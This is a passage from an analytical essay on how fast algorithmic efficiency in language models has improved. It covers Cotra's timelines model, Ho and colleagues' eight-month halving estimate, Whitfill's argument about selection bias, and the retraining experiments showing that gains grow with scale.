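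Kokotajlo later recalled that he had at the time gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, set each parameter to the value he believed, and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic could reply that a model isn't very informative if it gives either 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's opinions. Kokotajlo recalled that working through the model had changed his intuitions more than they had shaped its result.

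Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the most radical objection, which was that the entire method was flawed. He expected a change of paradigm that couldn't sensibly be described as reducing the compute existing methods need. Astral Codex Ten compares this to building an aeroplane, which was impossible in 1900 and possible in 1920. On this view, Cotra's question of how fast the compute requirement halves has no useful answer, because the eventual system would not be a more compute-efficient version of anything that existed in 2020.

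Yudkowsky also thought the error was more likely to make the forecast too late than too early. *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review of the dispute, explains his view that evolution finds things largely by chance, while a human child learns as much as possible from limited experience. In his view, new paradigms would make AI training more efficient by making it less like evolution and more like childhood.

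In the judgment of Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, no such change had occurred by 2026. The biggest departure from earlier trends was a jump in 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering a question. The retrospective describes this as an important development but not the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted. The scaling laws mostly held, and effective compute remained a useful measure of progress.

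Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would have decades to look for better ones and would probably find them before then. Transformative AI could therefore arrive early if existing methods worked quickly or if something replaced them. This is a good reason to doubt a late median, but forecasters can't derive a halving time from it to use in Cotra's model.

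In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the report but still found its method useful, because he used it to set bounds on the date rather than to pick one. Assuming too slow a rate of algorithmic progress does less damage to that use, since it makes the forecast date too late, and a late date can still serve as a rough upper limit. The error is a serious problem for anyone who used 2050 as a best guess.

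### What the tournament forecasters assumed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a limited comparison between Cotra's assumptions and those of other forecasters. It brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar compared their answers to questions about AI with Cotra's inputs. The forecasters expected more expensive hardware and lower spending than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress.

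With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's estimates of how much compute transformative AI would need, her model gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. Both are well below the probabilities from her own inputs, so the faster algorithmic progress didn't make up for the slower growth in physical compute.

This isn't independent support for a faster rate, because the superforecasters were not choosing values for Cotra's model and Hadshar had to infer some of the inputs from their answers to other questions. They didn't accept the model's conclusions either. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance by 2070, about a ninth of the probability the model produced from their answers. They may have thought the compute requirement was far too low, or doubted that compute was the main obstacle. In either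 case, they had little reason to think hard about how fast the compute needed for a transformative model would fall.

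## The 2024 language-model study: a halving every eight months

Cotra had no measurement of algorithmic progress in language models, so she worked from image classifiers. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, three to four times as fast as Cotra had assumed. The estimate is very uncertain. Its published interval widened within the year, and under the most extreme version of an objection raised in 2025, the true rate could be slower than Cotra's.

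### The models and the tests

The study extends Erdil and Besiroglu's method for image recognition, which fits one equation to many published results. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that this method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models, mostly from published papers but including 25 they tested themselves. They had the publication date, parameter count, training set size and a test score for 231 of these. Some papers reported many similar models, so the researchers kept at most three per paper, which removed about 50 more. They also left out several kinds of model they expected to scale differently, such as small models trained to imitate larger ones.

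The scores come from three collections of text that researchers have used for years: Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. Each score is a perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The natural logarithm of perplexity, about 3 in this example, is the model's loss, which is the quantity that scaling laws describe.

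These tests provide a record from 2012 to 2023, but researchers didn't always run them the same way. By the study's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Switching from whole words to pieces of words once lowered an older network's perplexity by about 30 per cent with no other change. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to another model's training data cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress at the estimated rate.

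Ho and colleagues expected most such differences to add noise rather than bias, and they doubted that changes in testing could produce a 10 per cent improvement every year. That seems right for the trend as a whole, but they accept that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models.

### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

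L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss L has three parts. The first, E, is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is never fully predictable. The second shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two parts shrink.

This law describes one method of training. To allow for better methods, Ho and colleagues multiplied each of the last two parts by a factor that shrinks with the date:

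L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. Their main version sets E to zero, because their data were too noisy to estimate it, and gives each of the three tests its own A and B. In the conference version of the study, the other four values are:

| Symbol | What it measures | Estimate | 90% interval |
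|---|---|---|---|
| α_param | Benefit of more parameters | 0.083 | 0.058 to 0.102 |
| β_data | Benefit of more training data | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.050 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in using parameters | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.017 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in using data | 0.038 | 0.017 to 0.082 |

A year of progress shrinks the data term by a factor of e^β_year. A developer could get the same reduction with the old methods by using e^(β_year / β_data) times as much data. With the fitted values that is e^(0.038 / 0.030), or about 3.5 times as much. The effective amount of data therefore doubles in:

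β_data / β_year × ln 2 = 0.55 years

The same formula applies to parameters, where the yearly factor is 0.99, meaning practically no progress. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add:

halving time = ln 2 / (α_year / α_param + β_year / β_data)

This gives 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months, the median estimate from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data.

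The halving time is a ratio of small, uncertain numbers, so modest errors in them can change it considerably. If β_data were 0.020 instead of 0.030 and nothing else changed, the halving time would be about four and a half months. At 0.050, it would be about eleven months.

Taken literally, the fit attributes all the progress to better use of data and none to better use of parameters. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu had found almost no progress in the use of data. Neither split deserves much weight. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result for language models, while the overall rate was more stable. Resamplings that gave a higher value for progress in one input tended to give a lower value for the other, so the errors partly cancelled in the total. The equation also can't distinguish better use of data from improvements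 in the data itself.

### Choosing among the equations

The equation above is one of 15 structures that Ho and colleagues compared. Some gave each test its own rate of progress, some allowed progress only in parameters or only in data, and some let better methods change the exponents. They fitted each structure with six settings of a penalty that discourages large parameter values, making 90 combinations.

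They chose among them using leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the data, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred structure had an average squared error of about 0.047 at its best setting. One that gave each test its own rate did slightly better, at 0.042, but they wanted a single rate and a simpler equation.

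With no algorithmic progress in the equation, the error was 0.063, so including the date clearly improved the predictions. But much of that improvement doesn't require steady progress. An equation with no date but with separate exponents for Transformers and older designs reduced the error to 0.057, more than a third of the way to the preferred structure's result.

Combining steady progress with separate exponents for Transformers gave an error of 0.044. Ho and colleagues wrote that their preferred structure outperformed this combination. That was true in the preprint's results, but the combination did slightly better in the conference version's. The margin is too small to prove much, but the choice of structure matters for forecasting. If Transformers have their own exponents, their advantage changes with the amount of compute, and no single halving time applies at every scale. Retraining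 experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later found a difference of this kind.

The headline figure is the median halving time across the different structures, 7.5 months, which the abstract rounds to eight. This is equivalent to a 3.0-fold gain per year, which is why the same study appears elsewhere as "threefold a year". The preferred structure alone has a median halving time of 6.1 months, or a 3.9-fold gain per year. Over ten years, that rate would produce a gain about 25 times larger than a halving every eight months would.

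Several checks changed the preferred result little. Allowing for vocabulary size, adding an irreducible loss, or removing models that had trained on the test text gave medians between 5.4 and 5.7 months. The definition of training data mattered more. Some models train on the same text many times, and counting every repeated token as new data cut the median to 3.0 months. When Ho and colleagues also assumed a single pass for models whose papers didn't report the number of passes, the interval widened enough to include no progress. They had good reason to reject counting every repeat as new, since training on a text hundreds of times helps much less than training on new text.

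The study also used a simpler method, which was to track how much compute later models needed to match an earlier one. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. Each trend uses only a handful of models, and the preprint's estimates from this method ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months, so the choice of reference model matters a great deal. Still, these are the most direct measurements in the study, and both final estimates show slower progress than the headline figure of eight months.

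### How much better methods contributed

Although methods improved quickly, compute grew faster. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had, to estimate how much each contributed to the drop in perplexity from one model to another. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and training sets, and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods.

Methods account for a smaller share of the gain in comparisons that start later. Their share is about 24 per cent between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and about 7 per cent between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

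A falling share could mean that algorithmic progress slowed or that developers increased their spending faster. To distinguish between these explanations, the study estimated separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after several cutoff years between 2016 and 2020. The later rate was always faster, but much faster only for the 2017 cutoff. This favours faster growth in spending as the explanation, though the data were too sparse to detect a modest change in the rate of progress.

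For a compute-based forecast, the halving time matters more than these shares, because the shares also depend on how much developers spent.

### The Transformer and the Chinchilla law

The study also estimates the contribution of two specific advances. For the Transformer, the authors added a term that lets the design lower the loss by a fixed percentage, then fitted it to 103 Transformers and 127 other models. A Transformer's loss was 5.4 per cent lower than that of a non-Transformer of the same size and date, trained on the same amount of data.

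At 10^25 FLOP, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 9.6-fold, meaning that an older design would need nearly ten times as much compute to match it. The 90 per cent interval runs from 4.3-fold to 34.5-fold. The gain is large because loss falls very slowly as compute grows in the fitted equation. The central estimate equals about two years of progress at the study's average rate.

The Transformer was such a large advance that it is hard to tell whether the rest of the progress was steady. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation without Transformers, they had only about half the data, and the 90 per cent interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that methods were getting worse. The data therefore can't show how fast language models would have improved without the Transformer. A forecaster would want to know this before assuming that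 the trend will continue without another invention of that size.

The second advance is the Chinchilla law. Developers had followed an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, which led them to train very large models on relatively little text. GPT-3 used only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that smaller models trained on more text do better with the same compute.

Ho and colleagues lowered their estimate of the gain from this change between the preprint and the conference version. It fell from 1.75-fold to 1.25-fold for a model the size of GPT-2, and from fourfold to 1.6-fold for one the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's summary of the preprint equates the change to 8 to 16 months of progress. At a halving every eight months, the revised gains equal about three to five months.

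### Why the interval widened

The study's abstract has had two different intervals, and Ho published a third in 2026. Other estimates in the study's text and notes make the change easier to follow:

| Version | What the estimate covers | Median halving time | Interval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | Preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 95% |
| Preprint, March 2024 | Ten best combinations | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 95% |
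| Conference, 2024 | Preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months | 90% |
| Conference, 2024 | Preferred equation | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 95% |
| Conference, 2024 | All structures | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 months | 90% |
| Conference, 2024 | All structures | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 95% |
| Ho, 2026 | The study as a whole | 3x a year | 1.5x to 64x a year | 95% |

In the preprint's abstract, Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months, the 95 per cent interval for their preferred equation. That interval shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of models if the equation is right. In the conference version's abstract, they gave around 2 to 22 months, a 90 per cent interval that combines all the equations and so also includes uncertainty about which one is right. Most of the widening comes from including that uncertainty.

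The rest came from Ho and colleagues correcting errors in the data after a second review and changing how they combined the equations. The preprint's ten best combinations could include the same structure several times with different penalties, while the conference version used each structure once. The combined 95 per cent interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6 months.

The interval that Ho gave for Epoch AI in 2026, 1.5x to 64x a year, looks like the conference abstract's interval in different units. A halving time of two months is exactly 64x a year, and 22 months is 1.46x. If so, its confidence level is probably 90 per cent rather than 95. The conference version labels its range of 1.7 to 22.5 months as both. Its wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, would be about 1.4x to 10,000x a year. Ho and colleagues doubt the very fast end of these ranges, with good reason, since yearly improvements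 that large would have been obvious without statistics.

The slow end of the interval is more useful for judging the 2020 forecast. The preprint's headline interval excluded Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for image recognition. The wider interval includes it, and at the 95 per cent level just includes 24 months, the fastest halving time that Cotra used, but not her average of 29 months. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that Cotra's rate was too slow than it is for any particular replacement.

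### Whitfill's objection

All the study's equations treat developers in a given year as equally good, a flaw that none of these intervals allows for. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction.

If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The equation includes only the amount of data and the date, so the fit would attribute some of the benefit of better methods to data, making β_data too high. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β_data, so the estimate would be too low.

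The opposite pattern is also possible. A developer with excellent methods may release the best model without using the most data, while a weaker competitor tries to compensate with scale. The estimate of β_data would then be too low, and the study would overstate progress. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible and doesn't claim to know which dominates.

To analyse the bias, he simplifies the equation by ignoring the irreducible loss and assuming that the model is so large that only the data matter:

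ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

The new term ε measures how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that date. The study has no data on ε, so the fit has to leave it out. The fit therefore understates progress if ε rises with D and overstates it if ε falls as D rises.

Whitfill then simulated the effect using the real dates and training-set sizes from the study, with the true growth rate set at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. If an eight-month estimate were off by the same proportions, the true halving time would be about three months in the first case and sixteen and a half months in the second. Whitfill warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers' methods differ.

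He also compares the study's β with results from experiments that hold the training method fixed and so avoid this bias. Those experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' value was about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and β_year stays the same, the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be about six years instead of eight months, and Cotra's rate would have been too fast.

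Whitfill calls this a "first-pass" argument, and the ninefold correction doesn't fit well with his own equation. In that equation, loss falls over time because developers use more data and because methods improve. The fit has to match the total fall in loss, so if extra data reduced loss more than the study estimated, better methods must have reduced it less. With β at 0.37, training sets would have to grow only about 12 per cent a year to explain everything the study attributes to better methods. Training sets for language models grew much faster, so the corrected rate of progress would be negative. A negative rate is hard to believe after the invention of the Transformer, so selection bias probably explains only part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04.

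The two exponents also come from different equations. The equation fitted to the experiments includes an irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues set to zero. Subtracting this fixed floor from the loss makes the remainder fall faster in proportion, which gives a larger exponent. Ho and colleagues doubted that this explained the difference, because adding the floor hardly changed their exponents. But their estimate of the floor for WikiText-103 was about zero, so the check barely differed from the original fit. They thought it more likely that their data covered a range of compute in which small and large exponents are hard to tell apart.

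The underlying objection holds despite these problems with the ninefold figure. Developers do differ, the data don't show by how much, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias. Whitfill recommends running experiments that vary compute and methods independently, or finding something that changed developers' compute without affecting their methods.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho conceded that the assumption of equal methods was false and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but according to Ho it didn't change the numbers very much. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, partly because estimates that use other methods and data also show fast progress. Those estimates offer some support, but most of them also rely on published models rather than experiments, so the same bias could affect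 them.

### The limits of the data

The data end in 2023, and most of the models were small. About 80 per cent of those whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 used about thirty times the upper figure, and Llama 3.1 405B thousands of times that figure. Applying the eight-month rate to the largest current models therefore means assuming that improvements measured mostly on small models carry over to large ones.

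The study also covers only pretraining. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompting a model to reason step by step, and having it search among possible answers, all of which can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its perplexity on Wikipedia. These methods have become more important since 2023, so total progress could be faster than the study's estimate even if its figure for pretraining is right.

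Ho and colleagues did not project their trend forward. They thought future progress might slow if researchers had already found the easiest improvements, or speed up if interest and investment kept growing.

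## Retraining old and new designs: gains that grow with scale

Whitfill proposed correcting for selection bias by running experiments that vary methods and compute independently. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did something close to this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised. They retrained small LSTMs and Transformers and found that most individual improvements save little compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Extending their curves to 2023 gives algorithmic progress of about 2.1x a year since 2012, which halves the compute needed every eleven months, and most of that progress comes from two changes.

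The revision changed many of the numbers. The current total gain by 2023 is 3,360x. Earlier summaries give 6,930x by 2023 or 21,400x by 2025, and the conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930x.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues define compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, whereas forecasters usually treat it as a single number. If a new algorithm needs compute C / f(C) to match the performance of a model trained with an old algorithm and compute C, then the gain at C is f(C).

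If f is 3 at every value of C, the new algorithm always needs a third as much compute as the old one, and one experiment at any size is enough to measure the gain. If f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a gain measured at one amount of compute holds only for that amount. f is undefined if the old algorithm stops improving before it matches the new one, because no amount of compute would then be enough.

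### Single changes at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements by undoing them one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on a large collection of web text. This is an easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, but it was the lowest loss every version could reach.

| Change | What it does | Gain |
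|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers passed between layers in a stable range | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adapts the size of each training step to each parameter | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Changes a function inside each layer | 1.17x |
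| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how the step size falls during training | under 1.05x |

They also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, inner function and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the current design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33x. For the whole step from an LSTM to the current Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They attribute these gaps to the parts of a design working best together, so that one old part reduces efficiency more in a new design than it did in the old one.

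The two shortfalls are largely the same result. Each is a factor of about 2.7, and the LSTM comparison includes the four changes that separate the two Transformers. The shortfall also depends on how the gain is calculated. These figures come from curves fitted to many training runs, but in the individual runs the four changes together gained 2.7x, much closer to the predicted 3.55x. Either way, going from an LSTM to a current Transformer saved less than 10x at this scale.

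Some changes are hard to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for these from published work. They allow up to 2x for mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only a few of its specialised sub-networks for each token. They allow less than 10x in total for everything they didn't test, which brings the overall gain at small scale to less than 100x. The 2024 fit to published models implied 22,000x.

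Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already tried to separate improvements that need scale from those that don't. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and compared how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
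|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus faster attention software | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

The last two rows are forms of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates tokens to each other, that use less compute. A gain below 1 means the change wasted compute. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that these two forms of attention improve with scale, while the other changes help at every size.

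The study's table supports its claim about attention better than its claim about the other changes. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The results for attention at the larger size also conflict with each other. Both versions reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The study tested only two model sizes and stopped its runs after about a twelfth of full training, so it can't establish a trend in either direction. It does show that a gain measured on a small model is an unreliable guide to the gain on a larger one.

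### The LSTM against the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested more model sizes, training Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on 40 tokens of text per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the Transformer and 10^17 for the LSTM, each less than a millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

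They assumed that both designs have the same irreducible loss, 1.9, and fitted a curve to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It is 0.093 for the current Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute than the current Transformer, and the ratio between them grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The two Transformers have similar exponents, so the changes since 2017 give about the same gain at any scale. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

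The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes the Transformer about 10^15 FLOP. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needs about 26 times as much, according to the first version of the study, and the current curves imply nearly the same figure. But that figure is partly an extrapolation, because the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, several times its largest run. Between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, where there are LSTM results, the Transformer's fitted advantage grows only from about 7x to 13x.

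Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain in translation gives the curves some support. The Transformer in that comparison used about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, and on the fitted curves, the Retro Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is roughly 55x at that level of compute. The agreement is partly luck, since translation quality and loss on web text are different measures. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20x to 50x from the Transformer's original translation results, but they compare the Transformer with the best rival systems of the time, including one that wasn't recurrent.

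### Splitting compute between model and data

The other large scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. They switched from the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended in 2020 to the Chinchilla law. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule.

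Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, about 1.8x at 10^21, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7.3x at 10^23. Kaplan and colleagues had worked with models small enough that the mistake made little difference, and it became significant only as training runs grew.

But developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule that closely. At GPT-3's compute, Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule calls for about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 used about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Under the same fitted law, the better split would have reduced the compute GPT-3 needed by a factor of about 3, while the formula gives 11.

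### Rebuilding the total

To turn these curves into a history, Gundlach and colleagues needed to know how much compute developers used each year. They took the trend for notable AI models, which grows 4.2-fold a year and reaches about 10^22 FLOP in 2023. The gains at that point are:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Grows with compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352x | Yes | 72% |
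| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | Yes | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | No | 12% |

The three factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor, 2.6x, is roughly the 1.33x from the four Transformer changes multiplied by the 2x allowed for mixture of experts.

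This total doesn't depend on how closely developers followed Kaplan's rule. The experiments trained Transformers on ample data, so the fitted curves give the product of the first two gains, about 1,300x. The formula for Kaplan's rule affects only how that product is split between them, so if 3.7x is too high, 352x is too low by the same factor.

The total is still well below what the 2024 estimate implies. A halving every eight months compounds to about 93,000x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, nearly 28 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with a gain of 22,000x, which would leave a factor of only about 6.5 unexplained, but that gain covers just the nine years from 2014. Comparing yearly rates is safer: 2.1x for their total and 2.8x for the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements that nobody tested could account for the difference.

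The result also depends on the choice of compute trend. The largest training run of 2023 in Epoch AI's model used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, over a thousand times the trend value. At that scale, the same curves would give a total of around 40,000x, or a halving every eight to nine months. This is close to the 2024 rate, but it requires extending the curves even further beyond the experiments.

### How far the curves have to stretch

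Ho points out in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the compute at which the gain is estimated. He adds that the gain's dependence on scale might change at larger scales, and he would like to see the experiments repeated with larger models.

An LSTM with a 1,300-fold disadvantage would need about 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used only about 10^17. The total therefore assumes that the LSTM curve stays straight for eight orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

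Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the two exponents. When they varied that difference by 25 per cent either way, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, which corresponds to halving times from about fifteen months to just under nine. When they changed the exponents without holding the loss fixed, the total ranged from 17x to 2.16 million x. This wider range exaggerates the uncertainty because it includes curves that don't fit the experimental results.

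The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25 per cent. The tuning of the LSTM is a bigger worry. They searched carefully for the best learning rate at each size, and they checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. But most of the other settings came from a 2017 study of a 10-million-parameter model, and even one such setting can matter a lot. In one test, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, getting the same improvement by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute, a factor as large as the LSTM's entire disadvantage at small scale.

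Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well, and few have made the same effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponent. Text length may also matter, because both designs trained on 128-token passages, which gave the Transformer little chance to show an advantage on long documents. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which may have handicapped it.

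The Transformer probably scales better than the LSTM, given the translation results and the clear difference in slope. The 352x figure is much less certain, and an error of a factor of ten in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

### Progress against which design

Because gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of current mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows along the historical trend.

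The efficiency of this series grows 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because every increase in compute widens the Transformer's lead. Its gain over dense Transformers, the ordinary kind that use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2x. Someone who used LSTMs as the reference would report a halving time of about 17 months, even though nobody had improved the algorithm.

Both measurements are correct, but gains over an old design such as AlexNet don't show how much next year's methods will improve on this year's. A forecast that starts from 2020 methods already has the Transformer in its baseline, so counting the whole gain over the LSTM would overstate future progress.

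The dependence on compute also conflicts with the usual forecasting formula, which treats algorithmic progress as independent of physical compute. In the example, the 63 per cent comes entirely from compute growing 4.2-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, the same curves would give about 9 per cent. If most gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress would slow as spending neared the ceiling in Epoch AI's model, which is when the forecast relies on that progress most.

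Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by James Tillman, quantifies this using the first version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM. Without that change, the study's other improvements together give a gain of about 3x over the eight years.

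Tillman thinks scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found, because they treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. He cites one scaling study that puts the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20x at 10^20, with both gains still growing. The studies disagree too much to settle the size of the gain, but if 7x were right, the total for 2023 would rise to about 12,000x, and nearly all of it would depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the newer ways of scaling mixture of experts fall outside the years they studied.

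### Is the eight-month rate an artefact?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws the strongest conclusion from these experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he calls the eight-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact" of the method behind it. In his example, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, a measurement against LSTMs would show an extra tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years.

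Byrnes estimates that changes to core methods, such as architectures and optimisers, have produced a gain of perhaps 10x since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He allows up to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2x for changes they left out. A tenfold gain in eight years is a halving about every 29 months, almost exactly Cotra's average. But the estimate excludes better data, longer context windows, more efficient use of hardware and the later stages of training, all of which he considers important.

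His estimate is rough. He says that he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience training language models. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that core methods account for a factor of 5 in this 600-fold saving, and that hardware, software optimisation and data account for the rest. The breakdown shows that his view is possible, but doesn't test it, because he chose the factors to fit the total.

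One commenter objected that recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 use dozens of techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and that one of them, an optimiser called Muon, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. Gundlach replied that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the period of the estimate it tries to explain. The study therefore provides little evidence about the last three years Byrnes considers, for which he relies mostly on his own allowance of 2x.

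Another commenter questioned whether the 2024 method would make the mistake in Byrnes's example. The data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute, so if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. That is right in principle, but later models also tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of date and compute hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also couldn't rule out scale dependence when they compared equations.

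The gain is real, and "artefact" is too strong a word if it suggests otherwise. A developer who still used LSTMs in 2023 would have needed far more compute for the same performance. But the experiments undermine the idea, suggested by a constant halving time, that the gain came from a steady supply of new inventions, each equally useful at every scale.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that the experiments lend considerable support to scale dependence, and that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading because they ignored it. But he doesn't think it explains everything. Scale-dependent designs should stop producing large gains when training compute stops growing, yet models had continued to improve over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for that improvement. Gundlach and colleagues ran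 no experiments on data or post-training.

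## Better data against better model design, 2019 to 2025

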